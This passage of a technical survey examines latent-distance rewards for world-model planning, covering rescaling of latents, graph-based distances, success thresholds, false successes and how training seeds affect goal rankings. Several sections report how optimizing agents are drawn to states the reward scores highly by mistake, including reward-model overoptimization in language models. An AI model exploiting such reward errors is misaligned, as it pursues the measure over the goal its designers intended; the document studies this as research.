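Some training objectives do not determine the scale of each latent coordinate. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analyzed this for linear models that recommend items, such as films, to users. The data matrix *X* records which user chose which item. Training finds two matrices, *L* and *M*, that make *XLM*ᵀ close to *X*. The rows of *XL* are the users' latents and the rows of *M* are the items' latents. The dot product of a user's latent and an item's latent predicts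 whether that user will choose that item.

Two common penalties keep the matrices from overfitting:

- λ‖*LM*ᵀ‖², which penalizes only the product of the matrices
- λ(‖*XL*‖² + ‖*M*‖²), which penalizes the two sets of latents separately

Under the product penalty, multiplying any coordinate of the users' latents by a constant and dividing the same coordinate of the items' latents by it changes neither the predictions nor the loss. But it can greatly change the cosine similarity between two items. Suppose two items have the latents (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Tripling the second instead gives a cosine of −0.8. If the latents have as many coordinates as there are items, one optimal solution gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero.

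The separate penalty removes this freedom, because enlarging one set of latents and shrinking the other changes the total penalty. The solution is then unique up to rotation, and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique values are the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable rescalings under the product penalty produced very different patterns of item similarity, and the separate penalty produced another.

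The same rescaling also changes Euclidean distances, so the problem is not specific to cosine. Weight decay removed this same freedom to rescale in Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoder. A designer would normally choose between the penalties by how well the model predicts new data, and Steck and colleagues cite evidence that the product penalty does better.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but they did not test any. The encoders in RIG and LeWorldModel have less freedom than the product penalty allows, because both training objectives push the latents towards a standard Gaussian.

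Steck and colleagues suggest training with cosine similarity, normalizing the data before or during training, or comparing the model's outputs instead of its latents. For a variational autoencoder, the last option would mean comparing decoded images, which would have the same faults as pixel distance.

### Measuring distance through neighbors

You et al. kept LeWorldModel's encoder and changed the distance function. For one goal in their TwoRoom grid, Euclidean distance had ordered only nearby positions well. The pattern was similar across many goals on all four tasks, where the median latent distance rose with true distance only over a short range and then leveled off.

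To find out whether the encoder had lost the dot's position, You and colleagues made two-dimensional maps of the latents for the 1,882 grid positions. Three methods that rely on each latent's nearest neighbors recovered the layout of the rooms, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between distances on the map and in the room. Two methods that rely on the latents' overall spread or on all their Euclidean distances folded the rooms onto themselves, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.32. They concluded that the latents lie near a curved surface, like a rolled-up sheet of paper, where two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet.

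Their neighborhood graph cost estimates the distance along the surface in four steps:

1. Encode 5,000 training images, each from a different episode. Each latent becomes a node, *v*ᵢ.
2. Link two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest, and give the link a length equal to their Euclidean distance. If the graph is in separate pieces, join them by the shortest available links.
3. Compute *D*ᵢⱼ, the length of the shortest path between every pair of nodes.
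4. Attach the goal latent *g* and each predicted latent *q* to their four nearest nodes, and take the shortest total route:

min over *i*, *j* of ‖*q* − *v*ᵢ‖ + *D*ᵢⱼ + ‖*v*ⱼ − *g*‖.

If *q* and *g* are already close neighbors, the cost is their Euclidean distance. The intensive computation happens once, before planning, and each search then takes at most 7 percent longer.

For example, suppose the nodes form a U, with links of length 1 running from (0, 0) up to (0, 2), across to (2, 2) and down to (2, 0). The goal is at (0, 0). In Euclidean distance, the other tip is 2 from the goal, closer than the middle of the curve at (1, 2), which is 2.24 away. Along the graph, the tip is 6 away and the middle is 3 away, so the order reverses.

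Across many goals, the rank correlation between graph distance and true distance was 0.94 on TwoRoom and 0.99 on Reacher, but only about 0.75 on Cube and 0.55 on PushT. The table gives success rates (%) on the farthest goals for 300 start-goal pairs per task.

| Task | Euclidean distance | Same nodes, straight lines between them | Shortest path through the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27.3 | 41.3 | 94.6 |
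| Reacher | 80.6 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Cube | 34.8 | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| PushT | 12.8 | 9.8 | 27.9 |

The middle column shows an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method. Routing every distance through nodes penalizes predicted latents that are far from all training latents, which could have helped by itself. To test this, You and colleagues kept the nodes but replaced the path length *D*ᵢⱼ with the straight-line distance between nodes. Most of the improvement disappeared, so the improvement came mainly from measuring distance along the graph. Searching four times as many candidate plans did not make up the difference, as it raised success under Euclidean distance by at most 3.2 points.

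The improvement varied across goals. On TwoRoom's farthest goals, 223 of the 300 pairs had a higher success rate with the graph and none had a lower one. On Cube, 96 pairs improved and 26 got worse. For the nearest goals on Reacher and PushT, where Euclidean distance already worked well, the graph made no clear difference. All the goals came from episodes in the world model's training data, so the results do not show how well the graph would work for unfamiliar goals.

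You and colleagues also ran their exact-simulator test with the graph distance. On 100 of the farthest pairs in TwoRoom, replacing Euclidean distance with the graph distance raised success with exact predictions from 19 to 100 percent. Success rose from 38 to 74 percent on Cube and from 13 to 36 percent on PushT. The graph distance therefore does more than compensate for prediction errors. The remaining failures on Cube and PushT may come from contact. A gripper a few millimeters from a cube can't lift it, but the encoder may place that state next to one in which the gripper holds the cube.

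### Shortcuts through the wall

The graph fails when it links two latents from opposite sides of TwoRoom's wall, because the shortest path then runs through the wall. Having too few nodes or accepting too many neighbors can create such links. On the farthest goals, the standard graph had none and gave 95.7 percent success on one set of 100 pairs. With half as many nodes, one link crossed the wall and success fell to 73.3 percent. With 60 neighbors instead of 15, success fell to 45.0 percent. The five settings that did badly were the only ones with links across the wall, though using fewer nodes also makes the graph sparser elsewhere.

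The faulty graph from the third training seed, which had two links through the wall, used the standard settings. The success rate was 16 percent for the 33 pairs whose shortest path used those links and 96 percent for the other 67. The new seed changed which states counted as near the goal, and the agent usually failed on the affected pairs as a result.

The choice of distance function still mattered far more than the seed. Switching from Euclidean to graph distance raised success on these goals by 67.2, 64.3 and 55.0 points for the three encoders, while the seeds differed by at most 4.5 points with Euclidean distance. The gap between seeds widened to 9.7 points with graph distance, much of it because of the faulty graph. These figures measure changes in success, not how many states changed places in the ranking.

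### Changing the distance or retraining the encoder

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reaches a similar diagnosis with other distance functions. For one encoder on TwoRoom, latent distance fell slightly, rather than just leveling off, for positions more than about 120 units apart. In 26 of 37 failed attempts, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started. The study then replaced latent distance with two alternatives, without retraining the world model. The first was the distance between positions that a linear probe read from the latents. The second was a small network's estimate of the number of steps between two images, learned from recorded episodes.

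| Distance used by the planner | Success on goals 100 steps away | Cost of crossing the wall, relative to equally distant positions in one room |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 4% less |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | Same |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 24% more |

The estimated number of steps correlated less strongly with straight-line distance than the decoded positions did (0.82 versus 0.99), but it accounted for the wall. The result did not hold for every encoder. With Maes and colleagues' released model, decoded positions raised success from 14 to 70 percent, but a network that estimated steps reached only 34 percent. That model's predictions were less accurate, and the network was less reliable than the linear probe on inaccurate latents.

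The same study also found two encoders for which plain Euclidean distance worked fairly well. Its rank correlations with true distance were 0.872 and 0.846, and the agent reached 80 and 66 percent of the far goals. This architecture therefore does not always produce folded latents. With one seed per encoder, the study can't separate the effect of the training settings from chance.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* keeps Euclidean distance but changes how the encoder is trained. It adds two small networks that must infer the agent's actions from pairs of latents, and discards them after training. After one pass through the PushT data, success was 92.7 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for plain LeWorldModel. Linear probes scored almost the same on both encoders, but the average rank correlation between latent cost and true cost over random plans rose from 0.280 to 0.412.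 A second encoder trained from a different random seed had a correlation of 0.436, so changing the objective had a larger effect than this one change of seed. Better ranking does not explain the whole improvement, because a version with only one of the extra networks had a correlation of 0.420 but reached just 64.0 percent success.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, tested both remedies on one model. They trained LeWorldModel to predict several steps ahead and to judge whether one state is reachable from another within a given number of steps. With Euclidean distance still in the planner, the retrained model succeeded on TwoRoom 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for a model given the same amount of extra training. Then, without changing the retrained model, they changed the planner's objective to favor plans that passed through states from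 which the goal seemed reachable in time. Success rose again, to 98.0 percent on TwoRoom, and from 81.2 to 87.2 percent on Reacher.

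## What happens to success thresholds

LeWorldModel's planner needs only the order of the latent distances, but a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise also needs a success threshold. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) uses a fixed number for this threshold. A fixed number of centimeters means the same thing in every experiment. Latent distance has no physical unit, and its scale is set separately in each training run, so the same threshold can mean something different after the encoder is retrained.

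A success threshold is a fixed latent distance that the designer chose beforehand, so retraining the encoder can change which states count as successes. If retraining doubles all the latents, a threshold of 2.45 covers only the states that used to lie within 1.225 of the goal. In the four-point example, the plain encoder's latents are positions on a plane, so the success set shrinks to a quarter of its former area. The doubling doesn't affect rankings, because they compare two distances from the same encoder and both distances double.

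A threshold is more robust than a ranking in one respect. Retraining changes a 0/1 reward only for states that cross the threshold, so it could reorder the states inside the success set, or all the states outside it, without changing any rewards.

### A threshold in the four-point example

With a threshold of 2.45, the plain and stretched encoders give these rewards for reaching G:

| State | Plain distance | Plain reward | Stretched distance | Stretched reward |
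|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 2.83 | 0 | 2.97 | 0 |

The two 0/1 rewards agree on G and C and disagree on A and B. Their correlation is 0, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards. When the negative distances are used as rewards instead, the EPIC distance on the same four states is only 0.17. The threshold magnifies small differences in distance, so under the stretched encoder B misses it by 0.05 and gets a reward of 0 instead of 1. Without G, which every encoder places at distance zero, the correlation between the 0/1 rewards falls to −0.5 and the EPIC distance rises to 0.87.

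A threshold of 2.45 is unlucky because it falls in the narrow gap between A and B under the stretched encoder. With a threshold of 2.6, the stretched encoder would accept G, A and B, and the EPIC distance would be 0.46. With a threshold of 1.9, both encoders would accept only G, and the rewards would be identical. A strict threshold is therefore safer here, but it gives the agent less reward to learn from.

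### How latent dimension changes the scale

Changing the latent dimension changes the typical distance between states. LeWorldModel's regularizer pushes the *m* latent coordinates toward independent standard Gaussian distributions. If they match those distributions, the difference between two random latents has a variance of 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance averages 2*m*, with a standard deviation of √(8*m*). The distance itself is typically about √(2*m*), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large *m* is.

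With 64 dimensions, the typical distance is 11.3, so a threshold of 11.3 would accept about half of all random states. With 192 dimensions, the typical distance is 19.6, and the same threshold would accept fewer than one in a trillion.

The spread stays at about 1 while the typical distance grows, so the distances differ less in relative terms and a threshold becomes more sensitive to small errors in scale. The table shows what happens to a threshold that accepts the nearest 5 percent of random states when all the latents shrink or grow by 5 percent and the threshold stays fixed.

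| Latent dimension | Typical distance | Standard deviation | Accepted after shrinking | Accepted after enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 64 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 13% | 1.6% |
| 192 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 25% | 0.6% |

Scaling latents to unit length fixes the typical distance at about 1.41 for any large dimension, but distances still bunch around that value. Scaling reduces their standard deviation from about 9 to 6 percent of the typical distance with 64 dimensions, and from about 5 to 4 percent with 192.

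Measured distances come close to this calculation. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* examined a 192-dimensional TwoRoom encoder in which the latent distance averaged 19.5 over all 7,140 pairs of positions. It averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 19.7 for those 40 to 60 units apart, and between 19.9 and 20.7 for everything farther. The averages for near and far positions thus differ by less than 5. If a retrained encoder's latents were 20 percent smaller, positions 60 to 80 units apart would average 16.0, about the same as positions less than 20 units apart under the original encoder.

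A shift of 20 percent may be unlikely for LeWorldModel, because its regularizer pulls every coordinate towards unit variance. Without such a target, nothing keeps an encoder's scale the same when it is retrained. The scale can also change without retraining. The layer after LeWorldModel's encoder uses batch normalization, which rescales activations with statistics from the current batch during training and with stored averages afterwards. In some of Singh's runs, the stored averages fitted the network so badly that they inflated the validation loss by a factor of up to 300. The model that Maes and colleagues released did not have this problem. Recomputing the averages changes the latents, so a fixed threshold can accept different states even with the same trained weights.

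### Resetting the threshold for each encoder

A designer can choose one number and keep it, or set the threshold again after each retraining.

| Method | If retraining only rescales the latents | If retraining reorders the states |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Success set grows or shrinks | Success set changes |
| Quantile of distances between states known to match | Success set stays the same | Success set changes |
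| Temperature and cutoff fitted to held-out data | Success set stays the same | Success set changes |
| Separately trained success classifier | About the same, apart from chance in training the classifier | Classifier can correct this, unless the encoder has merged the states |

Thresholds can need resetting even when encoders differ in more than scale. Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, used eight encoders to find similar functions in programs for household appliances. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which uniform scaling doesn't affect. The strictest cutoff that kept every pair that passed a set of compatibility checks ranged from 0.528 to 0.915 across the encoders. One encoder's cutoff of 0.706 would have rejected at least one of these pairs with another encoder, whose cutoff was 0.644, and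 let through hundreds of wrong pairs with a third, whose cutoff was 0.886. The eight encoders differ in architecture and training data, so the cutoffs for two seeds of one encoder should be closer together.

A success threshold can be set from the latent distances between matching states. The simplest version collects pairs of images that show the same outcome, such as a closed drawer under different lighting, and sets the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of their distances. *Wish you were here* uses a related rule, which sets the threshold to the mean distance between demonstration frames a few steps apart, plus a chosen number of standard deviations. Doubling the latents doubles the distances and both thresholds, so the success set stays the same.

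*Wish you were here* used a gap of ten steps between the frames for the two easier tasks and five for the two harder ones. A gap of one step made the threshold too strict, because demonstrations contain slow phases in which neighboring frames are almost identical. Too large a gap made the threshold too loose, so the agent received rewards for states that were not successes.

This recalibration corrects for changes in the encoder's overall scale, but different states can still count as successes. Suppose a demonstration in the four-point example goes from B to C to A, and the designer sets the threshold to the average step. The threshold is 2.12 for the plain encoder and 2.11 for the stretched one, so their overall scales are almost the same. However, G and B count as successes under the plain encoder, while only G does under the stretched one. Raising the stretched encoder's threshold enough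 to include B would also include A, because that encoder places A nearer to G than B is.

Even with a single encoder, one threshold may not suit every goal. *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning* (2023) describes this problem in image search, where two pictures of T-shirts can be much more or less similar than two pictures of coats. It proposes a score for how much a threshold's performance varies across classes. A latent-distance reward could likewise need a separate threshold for each goal, and calibrating each threshold requires images that match its goal.

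If the encoder is trained so that latent distance equals the number of actions between two states, the success threshold is a number of actions. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains the encoder this way and gives a reward of 1 when the estimated distance falls below a threshold. As the policy improves, however, the agent needs fewer actions to cover the same ground, so the distances shrink and a fixed threshold accepts more states. The paper calls this the expanding ε-sphere. The episode also ends as soon as the agent enters the set of accepted states, so the agent gets no practice at the remaining steps to the goal.

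The success set grew much less when the distances were estimated from random actions taken at the end of each episode. Agents trained with either kind of distance reached about the same number of goals, but this count used true distance and a fixed threshold.

**A fitted temperature.** Schaffer and colleagues propose the score exp(−*d*/τ) for their industrial arm and count an attempt as a success if the score is at least a cutoff η. This is the same as requiring

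*d* ≤ τ · ln(1/η),

so for a yes-or-no decision only the product on the right matters. With τ = 3.53 and η = 0.5, for instance, the threshold on *d* is 2.45. They would choose τ on training or held-out data and fix it before the agent starts learning. For the cutoff, one variant uses successful examples only, and another also uses a limited number of labeled failures. The score can also be the lowest over the last few frames, so that a brief visual match doesn't count.

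The September 2026 paper sets targets of accepting at most 2 percent of failures and at least 90 percent of successes. These are still plans, since the paper reports trials of the robot's existing policy but none of the reward. To show with 95 percent confidence that the reward accepts fewer than 2 percent of failures, an evaluator would need to test it on 149 failures and find no false successes. The existing policy failed in 22 of 50 trials, and finding no false successes among those 22 would show only that the rate is below about 13 percent. The images need labeling only once, because the designer can encode them again after retraining and refit the cutoff.

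Schaffer and colleagues also suggest training a small network on the frozen latents to separate successes from failures. This classifier can change the shape of the success set. In the four-point example, it could learn to weight the stretched coordinates differently and accept B without A. It needs labeled failures as well as successes, and the designer must retrain it for each encoder, because even a rotation of the latents, which leaves every distance unchanged, would make the old classifier useless.

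A classifier inside a planner also has to judge predicted latents, which can differ from those of real images. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* measured this effect on its network that estimates the number of steps to the goal. With Maes and colleagues' released model, the average error was 10.4 steps on real images and 18.0 on predicted latents. Training on both reduced the errors to 7.4 and 8.2.

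When the true positions of some training images are known, the designer can use a simpler solution: fit a linear probe that decodes position from the latent, and set the threshold in real units. In the same study, a probe fitted to 350 positions was off by 1.72 units on average, in a map where distances run to almost 300. Refitting the probe after each retraining would keep the success set nearly the same, as long as the new encoder still encodes position accurately.

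### Where failed attempts stopped

You et al. set no latent threshold, but one would have accepted the three failed TwoRoom attempts described earlier, even though the agent stopped far outside the 16 pixels that count as success each time.

| Where the agent stopped | Shortest route left to the goal | Rank of the position by latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| In a far corner of the starting room | 93 pixels | Nearest 5% |
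| Against the far wall of the starting room | 109 pixels | Nearest 30% |
| In a pocket beside the doorway | 83 pixels | Nearest 3% |

These regions exist because the latents lie along a curved surface that bends back towards the goal's latent. How much they matter for a threshold depends on the size of the true success set. The maps use a grid with 4 pixels between positions, so about 50 of the 1,882 positions, or 2.7 percent, lie within 16 pixels of a goal. A threshold that accepted the nearest 5 percent would cover 94 positions, and at least 44 of them, almost half, would be false successes. A threshold loose enough to accept the second stopping point would cover about 565 positions, and at least 91 percent of them would be false successes. Even a threshold that accepted only as many positions as the true success set contains would come close to accepting the pocket beside the doorway.

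In the exact-simulator test, the agent also stopped beside the doorway in the 11 near pairs that failed only with exact predictions. It stopped 32 to 68 pixels from the goal and never came closer than 26 pixels. On the straight line from the stopping point to the goal, the latent distance fell below its value at the stopping point only very close to the goal. A threshold loose enough to accept such a stopping point would split the success set into separate regions, one around the goal and another beside the doorway. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) shows a similar failure: LeWorldModel's planner stopped near the wall in the paper's TwoRoom test and reached only 1.7 percent of the goals within the limit of 50 actions.

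A false success does more harm under a 0/1 reward than under negative distance. With negative distance, an agent in the pocket would still gain by moving to the goal, if it found the way. With a threshold that accepts both the pocket and the goal, the reward is 1 in either, so the agent has reason to prefer whichever it can reach sooner. If the episode ends at the first success and the discount factor is 0.99, reaching a false success after 10 steps gives a discounted return of 0.90, while reaching the goal after 60 steps gives 0.55. The reward in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) creates the same incentive by penalizing the agent for every step before success.

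### Comparing success sets across retrained encoders

Two quantities would show how retraining affects a threshold. The first is the overlap between the success sets *S*₁ and *S*₂ that two encoders give for the same goal:

overlap = |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂| / |*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂|,

the number of states that both encoders accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In the four-point example with a threshold of 2.45, it is 1/3. The calculation should leave out the goal image itself, which every encoder accepts, and the overlap is then 0. If two encoders each accepted a random 5 percent of states, the expected overlap would be about 0.026.

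Computing the overlap with a fixed threshold, and again with a threshold recalibrated for each encoder, distinguishes changes in the latent space's scale from changes in its shape. If one encoder's two-dimensional latents are exactly double the other's, the overlap is about 0.25 with a fixed threshold and 1 after recalibration. For the plain and stretched encoders, the overlap stays at 0 when the thresholds are recalibrated so that each encoder accepts one state besides G.

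The second quantity is the false-success rate, the share of true failures that an encoder accepts. Measuring it requires a simulator or a person to decide which states are real successes. Schaffer and colleagues' 2 percent target refers to this rate, but the share of accepted states that are failures also depends on how common success is. If an encoder met both of their targets on the TwoRoom grid, it would accept about 45 true successes and 37 false ones, so 45 percent of the states it accepted would be failures. On the 50 robot trials, where over half of the attempts succeeded, the same rates would make fewer than 2 percent of the accepted attempts failures. Reports of the false-success rate should therefore also give the share of accepted states that are failures.

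Encoders with equal false-success rates can still make different mistakes. Measuring the overlap between their false successes would show whether they do, and whether requiring several encoders to agree would help. If three encoders each accepted 2.4 percent of failures, roughly the minimum for the 5 percent threshold in TwoRoom, and their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only about 0.0014 percent. If they made the same errors, the rate would stay at 2.4 percent. You et al. trained three TwoRoom encoders but published maps for only one, so a first estimate of the overlap would require encoding only 3,764 more images, plus the goals.

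## What the variance says about who supplies the goal

Suppose a designer trains an encoder twice with the same goal image, training data, objective, architecture, latent dimension, normalization and distance function, changing only the training seed. The first encoder places state B nearer to the goal than state A, and the second reverses that order. The designer's choices were the same both times, so the change in order came from the training run.

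This claim covers only the differences between the two encoders. Where they rank states the same way, the agreement could come from the goal image, the other design choices, or a tendency the learning algorithm has with every seed.

The example is a case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies this term to any training pipeline that could return many different models with equally good results on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In every application, models that had seemed equivalent behaved differently on stress tests, which check specific behavior that ordinary held-out tests miss. For an encoder,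 the order of A and B for a given goal can serve as a stress test, since neither the training loss nor a linear probe checks it.

### Dividing the variance

We can express the claim as a number by subtracting B's latent distance to the goal from A's and dividing the difference by the encoder's average distance, so that the encoder's overall scale doesn't matter. The resulting margin, *m*, is positive when A is farther from the goal than B and negative when A is nearer.

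The law of total variance then splits the variation in *m* into two parts. With *c* for the design choice that varies,

Var(*m*) = E[Var(*m* | *c*)] + Var(E[*m* | *c*]).

The first part is the variance across seeds within each option, averaged over the options. The second is the variance between the options' averages. In this invented example, a designer trains three encoders and applies two normalizations to the latents of each.

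| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Variance across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First normalization | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0267 |
| Second normalization | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0267 |

The variance across seeds averages 0.0267. The means for the two normalizations each lie 0.15 from the overall mean of 0.25, so the variance between normalizations is 0.0225. Seeds account for 54 percent of the total variance of 0.0492, and normalization accounts for 46 percent. If the three seeds are treated as a sample of those the designer might have used, the usual small-sample correction (dividing by two instead of three) raises the seed variance to 0.04 and its share to 64 percent.

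The seeds' share also depends on what is measured. B is nearer in five of the six cases, and A is nearer only for the first seed under the second normalization. Recording only the order, with 1 for B nearer and 0 for A nearer, raises the seeds' uncorrected share from 54 to 80 percent. The margins vary equally under both normalizations but never change sign under the first.

Suppose the second normalization had instead given 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The variance within each normalization would be the same, so the formula would still assign 54 percent to seeds. But each encoder's average over the two normalizations would now be 0.25, so no seed would give a larger margin on average. The whole 54 percent would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of the seed depends on the normalization. Splitting the variance by seed first would assign all of it to normalization, so reporting the interaction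 separately is clearer. For a designer who has already settled on one normalization, the interaction counts towards the seed's share, because retraining can produce any of the values for that normalization.

If the designer also tries a third normalization, which gives 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the variance across seeds is still 0.0267, but the seeds' share falls from 54 to 16 percent because the options now differ more. With only one normalization, the share would be 100 percent. Because the share depends on which options are included, a report should also give the variance itself.

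The goal image was the same throughout, so it contributed nothing to the variance, even though it may determine most of the ranking. Measuring its contribution requires more than one goal image. For example, if the first normalization gave margins of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 for a second goal, the goal image would account for 86 percent of the variance and seeds for 14 percent.

A full ranking involves many pairs of states. Dividing the summed seed variance of all pairs by their summed total variance gives one overall share. Averaging the pairs' separate shares would give pairs with little variance as much influence as pairs with a lot. PRESTO's sensitivity score also uses the variance within groups of models, and Wayland and colleagues list the seed among the choices it can cover.

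### An earlier division of variance

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) divided variance in this way for another property of encoders, disentanglement, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each true variable, such as an object's size or position, affects its own latent coordinate and no others. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image datasets, using six training methods, six regularization strengths per method and 50 seeds for each combination. They scored every model with six measures of disentanglement.

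The method alone explained 37 percent of the variance in scores, averaged over datasets and measures. Method and regularization strength together explained 59 percent, and Locatello and colleagues attributed the remaining 41 percent to the seed. A model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

The shares behind these averages varied widely between datasets. Method and strength together explained 93 percent of the variance for one measure on one dataset, but 4 percent for the same measure on another. Averaged over the six measures, the seed's share was 17 percent on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, about 40 percent on a set of simple shapes, and 68 percent on the same shapes against random noise.

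Locatello and colleagues chose the six strengths in advance, partly from ranges in earlier papers, and noted that other values might have favored other methods. A wider range would probably have reduced the seed's share of the variance, as the third normalization did in the example.

They also proved that unlabeled data alone can't identify the disentangled representation. For any set of two or more independent variables, infinitely many functions mix all of the variables without changing their joint distribution, and so without changing the distribution of images. Only biases in the method and the data can favor one representation over another. Mixing the variables need not affect a latent-distance reward. If they have standard Gaussian distributions, a rotation can mix them without changing their joint distribution or any distance. If they are uniform, no rotation can mix them all without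 changing their joint distribution, so the function has to bend the space, which can change goal rankings.

The 41 percent therefore does not measure how much seeds affect rewards. Rotating the plain encoder from the four-point example by 45 degrees would ruin its disentanglement without changing any distance. Conversely, the plain and stretched encoders are both perfectly disentangled, yet they rank the points differently.

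The extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures sometimes give different results about which representations are disentangled. Roy, Misra and colleagues compared six architectures on five datasets with three seeds each in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025). They cited Locatello and colleagues as a reason to use several seeds. No architecture was best on all five datasets.

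### Every seed can make the same mistake

One objection is that low seed variance does not show that the designer supplied the ranking. On the far goals in TwoRoom, the success rates of You and colleagues' three encoders were within 5 percentage points of each other, but all three failed on most of them. Distance was the main difficulty. When You and colleagues grouped the start-goal pairs by walking distance, success with the first encoder fell from 99.8 percent in the nearest fifth to 7.6 percent in the farthest. Graph distance solved most of the far goals with every encoder, so the encoders shared a problem.

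D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shared defects of this kind from underspecification. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark lesions they thought suspicious. The ink helped predict the label in the training data, so training favored using it, whatever the seed. Retraining reveals defects that vary from seed to seed but not ones that every seed shares.

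The objection is correct. Seed variance gives at best a lower bound on how much of the goal the learning algorithm supplies, because the algorithm may also supply some of what all the encoders share.

Measuring the shared part requires an independent statement of what the designer wanted. If the intended margin is *m**, the average squared error splits into

E[(*m* − *m**)²] = (E[*m*] − *m**)² + Var(*m*).

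Suppose the designer wanted A to be slightly nearer, with a margin of −0.2. Under the first normalization, the average margin is 0.4, so the shared error contributes 0.36 to the squared error and seed variance contributes only 0.027, or 7 percent of the total. Every encoder puts the states in the wrong order. The shared error could come from the data, the training objective or the distance function, but the equation can't be used to tell which.

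A designer who could state the intended margin for every pair of states would not need an encoder. But ordering a few dozen pairs by hand, or using true distances in a simulator, would be enough to reveal a large error shared by the retrained encoders.

### Design choices made for other reasons

Another objection is that the designer chose the normalization, which accounts for 46 percent of the variance in the example, and so seems to have supplied that part of the goal.

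But designers usually choose such settings to make training stable or fast, or to raise average success. D'Amour and colleagues warn that initialization schemes and step-size schedules can determine how a model behaves in use even when they don't affect its held-out performance. Weight decay had a comparable effect in Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoder.

A designer can cause a difference without intending it. Choosing the second normalization changes the margin between A and B, but a designer who chose it to stabilize training expressed no preference between those states. If the designer had compared the two rankings and picked the normalization that put B nearer, the same choice would have been a decision about the goal. Choosing the option with the best average success falls between these two cases, because it favors rankings that help the agent reach goals in general.

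If the designer chose the normalization for convenience, none of the variance in the example reflects a decision about the goal, but 46 percent does if the designer compared rankings first. The 54 percent from the seeds doesn't reflect such a decision in either case, provided the designer did not also select among seeds. A variance calculation can't distinguish these cases, so a report would have to describe how the designer made each choice.

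### States the agent never compares

A large seed variance might also be harmless. If the agent never visits the part of the map that contains A and B, their order doesn't affect what it does. Likewise, an agent that starts near its goal may need only the local order.

This is a good reason to give more weight to the comparisons that the agent makes. Those comparisons are harder to predict, because an agent that optimizes a reward seeks out states where the reward is high, including states where it is high by mistake.

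Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed this in language models in *Helping or Herding?*. They studied reward models, which learn to score new answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in seed. They used five seeds for pretraining, the initial training on general text, then fine-tuned each pretrained network on the task with five further seeds.

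On held-out examples similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers from a language model. On two of the tasks, writing summaries and giving helpful replies, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, at every model size.

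Some of these disagreements could be near ties, but reward models with other pretraining seeds gave the chosen answers much lower scores than the model that chose them did. Part of that gap is expected, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Reward models with the same pretraining seed as the model that chose the answers gave them higher scores than the others did, which suggests that they shared some of its errors.

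Training a language model on one of the rewards made the reward models' rankings of its summaries correlate less and less with each other, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak. During training, comparisons that had previously made no difference began to matter.

For a latent-distance reward, this means that demonstration frames are a poor guide to which comparisons matter. A better set would include the states that agents reach when they optimize each retrained encoder's reward, since each agent may find different errors. Seed variance in states that none of these agents can reach can be left out.

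### Policies that ignore distances

The last objection is that agents may not use the geometry of the latents at all. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), in which Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues trained simulated agents to navigate mazes from fixed sets of recorded movements. Each policy received its goal as a code, a list of up to 256 numbers. In the exact version, each number was the true shortest-path distance from one landmark in the maze to the goal. In the learned version, a network estimated these distances from the recordings. A third version replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed for each cell of the maze.

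The table gives success rates in a large maze for a four-legged robot, using a learning method called GCIVL.

| Goal code | Success rate | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | 30.0% ± 8.0 | 8 |
| Learned distances | 32.2% ± 8.9 | 8 |
| Random numbers | 31.9% ± 2.4 | 5 to 8 |

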